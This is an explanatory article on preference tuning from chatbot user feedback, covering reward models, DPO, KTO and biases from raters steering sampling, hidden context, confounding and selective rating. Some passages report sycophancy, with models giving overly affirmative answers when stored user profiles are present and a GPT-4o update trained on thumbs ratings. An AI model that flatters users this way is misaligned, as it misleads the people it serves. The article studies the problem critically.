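# Preference tuning on user feedback when the rater also influences which responses are sampled

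## How do users' ratings become training data?

Preference tuning adjusts a language model so that it gives more of the kinds of responses people rated well and fewer of the kinds they rated badly. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. For years the ratings came mostly from paid annotators. Companies that run chatbots also collect ratings from users through thumbs-up, thumbs-down and similar buttons. A user who presses one of these buttons has usually also written the message that the response answers, and so influenced the response before rating it. Textbook accounts of preference tuning mostly start from a fixed list of prompts and a separate group of raters, so they leave out this double role.

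### From a message to a log entry

When a user asks a chatbot how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, the model conditions on the full context, $x$: the company's system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), any stored memory about the user, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the latest message. The model then builds a response $y$ one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

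A policy is a model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, given a context. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts. Sampling from a policy means drawing a response at random according to its probabilities. Suppose the wax question has only two possible responses, and the policy gives probability 0.7 to "freeze the wax and scrape it off" and 0.3 to "iron it through brown paper". About seven in ten users who ask the question then see the freezing answer, and they don't see the other one.

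Our user happens to get the ironing answer, likes it and presses thumbs-up. The company stores the context, the response and the rating. The model version and settings that produced the response are called the logging policy. A log that covers several months often contains responses from several logging policies, because the company has changed the model or its system prompt during that time.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training records built from user reactions at Meta. Each record holds up to ten turns of conversation history, the most recent prompt, the response, and a label, which is 1 if the user attached a heart-shaped "Love" reaction and 0 if not. Users have to press and hold on a message to leave a heart, and they do so for roughly 0.1% of the model's messages. A label of 0 can therefore mean that the user disliked the response,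 was indifferent to it, or didn't know the heart was there.

A heart or a thumb is a single rating, given to one response. Products also collect paired ratings by showing two responses to the same message and asking which is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a ChatGPT screen of this kind, with two responses so similar in content that the choice between them would almost certainly be noisy. A paired record has the form $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. Some interfaces let the rater say how much better the winner is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly discard that detail and keep only which response won.

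### Learning a score from comparisons

To learn from pairs, a developer needs some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

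Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, so comparisons within one context can't show whether its responses are better or worse than those in another context.

Nobody observes the scores, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate them. This is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

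$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. Training pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, hardest on the pairs that the reward model currently ranks the wrong way round.

Single ratings need a different loss, since there is no second response to compare. Han and colleagues treat the task as ordinary classification. Their reward model outputs a probability $p_\phi(x, y)$ that the response will receive a heart, and with $s$ as the 0-or-1 label they minimise the binary cross-entropy

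$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y, s) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s \log p_\phi(x,y) + (1-s)\log(1 - p_\phi(x,y))\big]$$

which pushes the prediction up for responses that got a heart and down for all the rest. Hearts are so rare that the team repeated or oversampled them until they made up 10% of a million training examples. The outputs must then run far above the true rate of one in a thousand, which does no harm if the score serves only to rank responses.

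### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

A reward model can score responses that no human has rated, and this is what makes it useful for the next step. The developer has the language model write fresh responses to stored prompts, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The combination of reward modelling and this step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. With $\pi_\theta$ as the policy in training, the goal is to maximise

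$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly. The second term is the KL penalty, which compares the new policy with the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the new policy gives high probability to responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the new policy closer to the reference policy.

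*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was fitted to, so a policy whose outputs differ greatly from that text can earn high but meaningless scores. Without a penalty, the policy may also come to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, which is worth having in view because it shows what the ratings can and cannot change:

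$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. In the tablecloth example, the reference probabilities are 0.7 for freezing and 0.3 for ironing. If ironing scores one point higher, its probability rises to 0.54 with $\beta = 1$, to 0.76 with $\beta = 0.5$, and to almost 1 with $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the reference policy gives once in a million times would need a reward about $14\beta$ higher to become as likely as one that it gives nearly always.

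### DPO, a loss on pairs

RLHF is cumbersome, since it involves training an extra model and sampling from the policy over and over. Rafailov and colleagues found that for paired data both can go. They solve the equation above for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The term with $Z(x)$ is intractable, because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both members of a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The cancellation depends on the two responses sharing the same $x$. What remains is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Write $r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio that measures how far training has moved a response's probability away from its reference value. The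 loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\, r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

The log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, serves as the reward. Each training step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and the step is larger the worse the policy currently orders the pair. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair gets equal weight. Later, pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin get little weight.

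The DPO loss rewards only a growing gap between winner and loser, and Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the loser's faster. Some of the lost probability may shift to responses that no rater ever saw. Many DPO variants alter the loss. IPO, for example, replaces the Bradley-Terry step.

DPO never samples during training, so it depends entirely on the responses already in the dataset. In the original recipe, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ generates two responses for every prompt. A developer who uses someone else's data may not have the model that generated it, in which case Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a stand-in on the winning responses. Practitioners prefer "on-policy" data, meaning data generated by the model being trained or a close relative.

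### KTO, a loss on single ratings

Most product feedback consists of lone thumbs, which DPO cannot use as they stand. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that needs only a response and a label of desirable or undesirable. The initials stand for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With $r_\theta(x,y)$ again as the log-ratio of the new policy to the reference policy, the loss is

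$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ according to the label. A thumbs-up pushes the response's probability up relative to the reference policy, and a thumbs-down pushes it down. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two policies, estimated in practice from responses matched with the wrong prompts in the same training batch. It stops the model from lowering the loss by crude means: if the policy drifts in a way that raises the log-ratios of all sorts of responses together, $z_0$ rises as well and the liked response gains nothing.

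The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for an imbalance between desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues got good results with one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, and at that ratio they recommend giving each desirable example 10 to 15 times the weight of an undesirable one. If a developer counted every message without a heart as undesirable, Meta's data would have a ratio nearer one to a thousand, far more imbalanced than anything they tried.

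KTO also gives almost no weight to examples whose log-ratio is already extreme in either direction. This protects the model against mislabelled data but risks ignoring correct ratings that are hard to fit. In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. This suggests that KTO's results did not depend on seeing both halves of each pair. These tests used standard research datasets, and thumbs ratings from a live product may behave differently.

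### What the losses leave out

Every one of these formulas conditions on $x$. A thumbs-up on the ironing answer is evidence about that answer in that full context, and the loss directly changes the answer's probability only in that context. Other contexts are affected because the same weights produce the model's responses to every prompt. The losses are averages over $\mathcal{D}$ with no term for who wrote $x$ or why, so a context that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that appears once.

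That omission mattered less when companies assigned the work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked responses from OpenAI's models. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions in OpenAI's web interface. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, and kept the users in the test data separate from those in the training data. The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts. For the most part, then, customers' prompts influenced which responses the model produced, but only the contractors scored them. The separation wasn't complete, because the contractors wrote some prompts themselves to get the project started.

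Paid annotators can also influence which responses they rate. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the annotator converses with the model and picks the better of two replies. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses. The worry is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. But a separate rater is awkward in a conversation of several turns, because whoever writes the next message already has to read each reply. An employer can at least choose the annotators, write their instructions, decide how much each contributes and discard a bad batch.

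A company that uses product logs gives up most of the control it has with hired annotators. Users pick the subject and the wording, decide whether to rate, and may rate as often as the product permits. There are still good reasons to want the data. Han and colleagues argue that data from annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers, can miss what ordinary users care about. User ratings are also cheaper to collect. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a by-product of running the service.

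Companies train on such logs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o that April added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Meta has trained Llama models against its heart-prediction score. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding tool Cursor, describes turning users' reactions to the live model into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

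In each case, the training data consist of responses that a policy gave in particular contexts, each with a rating. The standard methods treat the contexts as fixed and learn from the ratings. This leaves open what a model learns when the rater also influenced which responses appeared.

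## How does a rater influence what is sampled, and why does that bias the data?

A chatbot's policy samples each response, and the user can only change the context, ask for another sample, or decide what to do with the result. These choices still give the user considerable influence over the sampling distribution, meaning the probability that each response is shown to a rater.

### Routes from the rater to the data

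A rater influences what is sampled most directly through the wording of the prompt. In the tablecloth example, the model gave the ironing answer to the plain question three times in ten. A user who writes that her grandmother did this with an iron and brown paper, and asks how it works, will get that answer nearly every time. A steered prompt is one whose wording makes a response likely when the plain question, or neutral prompt, would rarely produce it. Some users steer on purpose, but most just mention what they already believe or want.

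Earlier turns have the same effect, because the policy conditions on them. If a user has complained twice that the freezer is full, the policy is more likely to give the ironing answer, and the complaints stay in the context for the rest of the conversation.

Custom instructions and stored memory carry the rater's influence from one conversation to the next. A user who has told the chatbot that she is a nurse and wants short answers will get different responses from then on, even on unrelated topics. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with two weeks of real context from 38 users. Stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative responses, including a 45% increase for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added context was synthetic, so part of the effect may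 have little to do with what the user said. In either case, a user with a stored profile may be rating responses that the profile has already made more agreeable.

A regenerate button gives the user extra draws. Suppose someone wants the ironing answer and will press the button up to twice to get it. Their chance of seeing it rises from 0.3 to $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 0.66. If the company logs every draw, ironing still makes up 30% of the draws across many such users. If it keeps only the response each user settled on, ironing makes up about 66% of the log, more than twice its rate under the policy. Editing an earlier message changes the context, and the abandoned branch of the conversation may never reach the training data.

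Many products also let the user choose the model. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a larger model can look worse in the logs merely because an automatic router sends it harder questions. Users create the same pattern when they save the larger model for their hardest questions. Suppose the larger model wins approval on 60% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones, and the smaller model on 50% and 85%. If four fifths of the larger model's questions are hard and four fifths of the smaller model's are easy, the logged approval rate is 66% for the larger model and 78% for the smaller one, even though the larger model does better on both kinds of question.

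Finally, the user decides which answers to rate. This doesn't change which answers the policy samples, but an unrated answer usually drops out of the training data or, as with Meta's hearts, counts as one the user didn't love. For recommender systems, *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes self-selection bias, which arises because users choose what to rate, from algorithmic selection bias, which arises because the system chooses what to show. What appears on a film site depends heavily on the company's algorithm, whereas a chatbot's answers depend heavily on what the user writes, so a chatbot user contributes to both biases.

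### The log as a product of factors

It helps to write down where a log entry comes from. Let $c$ stand for the user's type: the aim, expertise, taste and anything else about the person that matters. As before, $x$ is the full context and $y$ the response. Let $s$ be the user's verdict on the response, and let $m$ be 1 if the user records that verdict and 0 if not. With $\pi_0$ as the logging policy, the probability of one entry is

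$$P(c, x, y, s, m) = P(c)\; P(x \mid c)\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; P(s \mid x, y, c)\; P(m \mid x, y, s, c)$$

The log never contains $c$, and it contains $s$ only when $m = 1$.

Users control most of this. They write most of $x$, form the verdict, and decide whether to click. The company has some influence over $P(c)$ through its prices and advertising, and it adds its system prompt to $x$. $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the only factor the company fully controls. It is also the only one that anyone deliberately randomizes, and the company can compute the probabilities.

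In a conversation of several turns, the factor $P(x \mid c)$ has a structure of its own. Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $h_t$ for everything up to and including that message. Then, with $x = h_T$ at the last turn,

$$P(x \mid c) = P(u_1 \mid c) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \pi_0(y_t \mid h_t)\; P(u_{t+1} \mid h_t, y_t, c)$$

The policy samples each earlier response, but $c$ influences every reply the user writes. A user who objects to each freezing suggestion soon reaches contexts that a more compliant user never sees.

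Notice that $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ contains $x$ but not $c$. Once the context is fixed, the draw is a lottery that takes no further account of who is asking. Suppose that 1,000 users send exactly the same context and all of them rate the response. Chance decides who gets the freezing answer and who gets the ironing answer, just as chance decides who gets the drug in a clinical trial. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid x, y] = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}[s \mid x, y, c]$$

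and the weights $P(c \mid x)$ are the same for both answers. Any difference between the two average ratings, beyond luck, is due to the answers. A side-by-side comparison is better still, because one person judges both.

The rater's influence on sampling does not by itself bias a comparison between responses to the same full context. Those responses are sampled at random, so the comparison is a true experiment, but its participants are the people who wrote that context. Contexts with memory and several turns rarely repeat word for word, so most of these experiments have only one participant. If the company has set sampling to strongly favour the likeliest token, there is also little randomness in which response a participant gets.

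But a reward model has to predict ratings by other people and in other contexts, and randomly sampling responses within each context does not prevent bias in those predictions.

### Hidden context: one score for many kinds of people

The weights $P(c \mid x)$ average over people whom the reward model can't tell apart. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as any information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and the criterion the rater had in mind. Hidden context can also include a rater's changeable state. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest, so far only as a hypothesis, that sustained stress shifts raters' judgments in a common direction, so the shifts would not average out.

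Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for poorer students. When the company trains the chatbot on their comparisons, it stops mentioning the grant. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it adds $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points on average. But users prefer the answer that mentions it in only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer lower.

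They prove that this is a general property of the Bradley-Terry loss. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats an alternative:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses. The name comes from a voting rule, and the comparison with voting is apt: a vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. If hidden context only adds the same kind of noise to every response, the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average value and no harm follows. In general it doesn't, and no algorithm can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons, because identical vote shares are compatible with very different strengths of feeling.

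The Borda count also depends on which alternatives a response is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. Type A values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and type B values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average value. When the third response makes up 2% of the sample, DPO ranks the second response above the first. When its share rises to 4%, with the other two still equally common, DPO reverses that order. The example assumes unlimited data, so collecting more wouldn't fix this. If everyone had the same tastes, the shares wouldn't affect the order. When tastes differ, a rater who influences how often each response is sampled can also influence how DPO ranks two other responses, even if the responses themselves don't change.

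Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the more harmless. They trained a reward model that outputs a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number, then computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the text itself accounts for. It was 0.89 on the helpful half, 0.77 on the harmless half and 0.53 on the two combined, where the model had no information about which criterion a rater had used.

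Training on the mixture also made ordinary reward models prefer harmful answers more often. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the model trained on the harmless half preferred the harmful answer for under 4% of prompts, compared with about 25% for the model trained on the combined data.

### Confounding: the same trait picks the prompt

In the Pell Grant story, the well-off majority would have outvoted the rest even if the company had written the prompts and assigned them at random. Product logs add a further problem, because the trait that affects a user's ratings also affects what the user asks.

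Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt $X$ affects the two responses $Y$ and $Y'$. Prompt and responses together affect the rewards $R$ and $R'$ that the user privately assigns, and those rewards determine the label $L$, which records the preferred response. When users write their own prompts, the user's type $C$ has two arrows of its own:

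$$C \to X \qquad \text{and} \qquad C \to (R, R')$$

If a researcher assigns prompts at random, the arrow from $C$ to $X$ disappears, but the arrow from $C$ to the rewards remains. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context. When both arrows are present, $C$ is a confounder, a hidden cause that affects both what the policy sampled and how the user rated it.

Their formal treatment borrows from the study of medical trials. The treatment is the whole triple of prompt and two responses. For each user there is a potential outcome $L(x; y, y')$, the preference that this user would express if shown that triple. Each user sees only one triple or a few, so the developer must infer the rest from other people's data. Unconfoundedness is the condition that makes the inference legitimate:

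$$L(x; y, y') \perp (X, Y, Y')$$

The condition is that the preferences people would have are statistically independent of the texts they happened to see. If this holds, and every triple had some chance of occurring, then the average logged label for a triple equals the average the whole population would give. But the prompt is part of the treatment, and users choose it themselves, so the condition can fail even though the responses are sampled at random.

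In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, the model answers with a lot of jargon, and the experts like jargon. In a version with invented numbers, half the users are experts and half are laypeople. Experts ask a niche question 90% of the time, and laypeople do so 10% of the time. The model uses jargon in 80% of its answers to niche questions and in 10% of its answers to ordinary ones. Experts approve of a jargon-filled answer with probability 0.8, laypeople with probability 0.2, and everybody rates.

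Out of 2,000 conversations, 900 contain jargon, and experts read 730 of those. Jargon therefore has 69% approval in the log, although only 50% of all users would approve of it. Conditioning on the question doesn't remove the error. Jargon has 74% approval among niche questions, so a reward model will learn to favor jargon for such questions. A layperson who asks a niche question, such as a patient with a new and unusual diagnosis, will then get the kind of answer that only 20% of laypeople approve of.

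If the developer knew $C$, they could in principle correct the bias simply by estimating the average label separately for each type of user. This requires coverage (also called overlap or positivity) within each type, meaning that every response the developer wants to judge had a real chance of appearing in the logs for that type. For example, laypeople must sometimes have seen jargon-filled answers to niche questions, and experts must sometimes have seen plain ones.

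No collection of text literally satisfies this condition, because any collection leaves out almost every possible prompt and response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the condition to features of texts. They assume that a limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward. Some features describe the prompt, such as its topic, and others describe the response given the prompt, such as its correctness or length. Coverage then requires that every combination of features had a chance of occurring. If this requirement is met, a developer can predict the verdict on an unseen response from responses that share its features.

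What people want from a response depends on features of the prompt. The best length differs between summaries and stories, so a reward model that learned about brevity from summaries will misjudge stories. Some combinations of features also hardly occur. Complete answers are seldom short, and professional questions mostly get formal answers, which leaves few informal ones from which to learn whether professionals would mind informality.

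Confounding makes the gaps worse because each type of user has to supply all the combinations, and a user who writes prompts to suit one aim will supply only a narrow range of them.

### Two experiments on reward models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the consequences on HH-RLHF, where helpfulness and harmlessness stand in for the user's aim. The dataset's two halves differ in both their prompts and the criterion raters used. The helpful half consists largely of requests for assistance, and the harmless half contains many attempts to provoke bad behaviour. In the original data, each set of prompts is always paired with the same criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already extended the dataset with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which response to an ordinary request for help is more harmless.

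This let the researchers control the confounding with one number, $\rho$, the probability that a prompt's type matches the rater's aim. At $\rho = 0.5$, the prompt's type is unrelated to the rater's aim, as if prompts had been assigned at random. At $\rho = 1.0$, the type always matches the aim, as in the original data. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1.0, and trained three kinds of reward model on each. All three took as input the rater's aim and a numerical summary of the text, computed by Meta's language model Llama-3-8B with its weights left unchanged.

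- The base model feeds the aim and the text summary together into one small network.
- The multihead model first computes a shared set of features from the text alone, then passes them to one of two output networks, depending on the aim.
- The adversarial model adds a further network that tries to guess the aim from the shared features. Training penalises features that make the guess easy, which should remove traces of the prompt's type that have no bearing on quality.

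The test was to predict which of two unseen responses a rater would prefer. Guessing would score 50%.

| $\rho$ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
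| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 68.4% |

At $\rho = 1.0$, all three models fell below 55% on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness-minded rater faced with a provocative prompt. They still did well on matched cases, where the adversarial model reached its best score. A developer who held back part of the log as a test set would have seen only matched cases and concluded that the models worked well.

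The more sophisticated architectures helped considerably between $\rho = 0.5$ and $0.9$, but at $1.0$ they did slightly worse than the base model. As the theory predicts, a better architecture can learn more from a few mismatched examples but can't make up for having none. With one mismatched example in ten, the adversarial model recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost, and with two in ten, about three quarters. This gives companies with product logs a strong reason to show some prompts to people who didn't write them.

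The absolute scores warrant some caution because, even without confounding, the best model was right only 64% of the time on mismatched cases, and the labels on those cases were synthetic. Every record in training and testing also stated the rater's aim, which a chatbot company seldom knows. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that this does not reflect practice, and they suggest asking users for reasons or inferring their aims from past conversations. Without data on raters' aims, a reward model couldn't predict specifically what a user who prioritizes helpfulness would think.

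Their other experiment isolates coverage, without confounding. It used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each response has separate scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. The labels came from a formula that set a response's reward to one quarter of its truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score. The researchers drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the gap in truthfulness between the two responses and the gap in instruction-following had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They trained reward models on only the texts and the labels, then tested them on new pairs like those in training and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

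| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs like those in training | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy when the two features conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

A model learns how people trade truthfulness against obedience only from pairs in which the two conflict. If the gaps between paired responses on these two qualities follow a bell curve, half of all pairs conflict when the correlation is zero, but only about 14% do when it is 0.9. The problem was again hard to see on the ordinary test, where the loss was under two points, compared with almost seven on the conflicting pairs. Substantial correlation also occurs in real data, and across the whole of UltraFeedback it is 0.63. At $\rho = 1.0$ there are no informative pairs, but here they are only scarce, so a larger sample would help.

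### Selective rating: who bothers to click

Users don't rate every response they see, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. The last factor in the product, $P(m \mid x, y, s, c)$, depends on the user's verdict as well as on the user. This selective rating can invalidate even the experiment within a single context.

In the tablecloth example, suppose the company shows each answer to 1,000 people who asked the same question. Freezing works for 800 and ironing for 700. For either answer, 5% of disappointed users press thumbs-down. Ironing works immediately, and 4% of its satisfied users press thumbs-up. Freezing takes an hour, by which time most people have closed the window, so only 1% of its satisfied users come back to press thumbs-up.

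| Answer | Satisfied | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 800 of 1,000 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Ironing | 700 of 1,000 | 28 | 15 | 65% |

The logged ratings understate the quality of both answers and rank them in the wrong order. The answers were assigned at random, but the people who rated the ironing answer are no longer comparable with those who rated the freezing answer.

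In general, if a share $q$ of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users rate at rates $r_+$ and $r_-$, the approval in the log is

$$\frac{q\, r_+}{q\, r_+ + (1-q)\, r_-}$$

which equals $q$ only when the two rates are the same. The counts can't reveal the rates. Eight thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down from 1,000 people fit the story above, but they fit equally well if only 400 were satisfied, 2% of those clicked, and so did about 1.7% of the others. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, make the same point about topics: each topic supplies two counts, and there are three unknowns.

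They also simulated the effect with UltraFeedback, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. By those scores, about 62% of the responses were good. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the plain average of the ratings was 26%. The average was off by less than 3 points when both groups rated equally often, and by 43 points when the ratio was as high as thirty. Only one correction came near the truth, and it relied on outside estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. It gave 55%, with an interval of 38% to 72%. The two researchers, who work at Cisco, also cite their own earlier account of a live system, where raw feedback implied 34% quality and a corrected estimate implied 83%. The 83% comes from a correction, not an independent measurement, so it is better evidence of how far the estimates can diverge than of how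 good the system was.

The direction of the bias varies between platforms. Li and Dean (2022) point out in *Cross-Dataset Propensity Estimation for Debiasing Recommender Systems* that film-site users mainly rate films the site has already matched to their taste. In their simulations, the more a high opinion raised the chance of a rating, the worse three standard algorithms predicted missing ratings. With chatbots, complaints seem to be at least as common as praise.

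In real chats, too, users rate few answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers used the thumbs buttons on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in 2% of conversations. That is several times the rate of Meta's hearts. Asking users outright gets far more ratings. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a conversational system for Amazon's Alexa. The platform asked for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each chat, and users gave one in 43% of some 160,000 conversations.

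Users also express opinions in their next message, far more often than they click a thumbs up or down. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found such remarks in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection, and in 485 of 1,000 in WildChat, another. These remarks are no more balanced than the thumbs. In the Google logs, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise found that later messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat often contain negative feedback and rarely contain positive feedback. One likely reason is that dissatisfied users have to explain what was wrong to get a better answer, while satisfied users can leave.

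The best measurement of selective rating comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 227,000 of its conversations. About 31% of users ever gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they did so on roughly 4% of the bot's messages. The team then paid crowdworkers to judge samples of messages with and without ratings, an outside check that product logs normally lack.

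The crowdworkers called 82.5% of the unrated messages good, compared with about 68% of the rated ones, after weighting by how often each kind of rating occurred. Users therefore clicked disproportionately on bad messages. But only 48% of the clicks were thumbs-up, so a company that relied on the thumbs alone would have put the bot's quality at 48%, when the crowdworkers put it above 80%. Less than half of that gap comes from which messages users chose to rate. The rest comes from users and crowdworkers disagreeing about the same messages. For example, the crowdworkers approved of 53% of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical.

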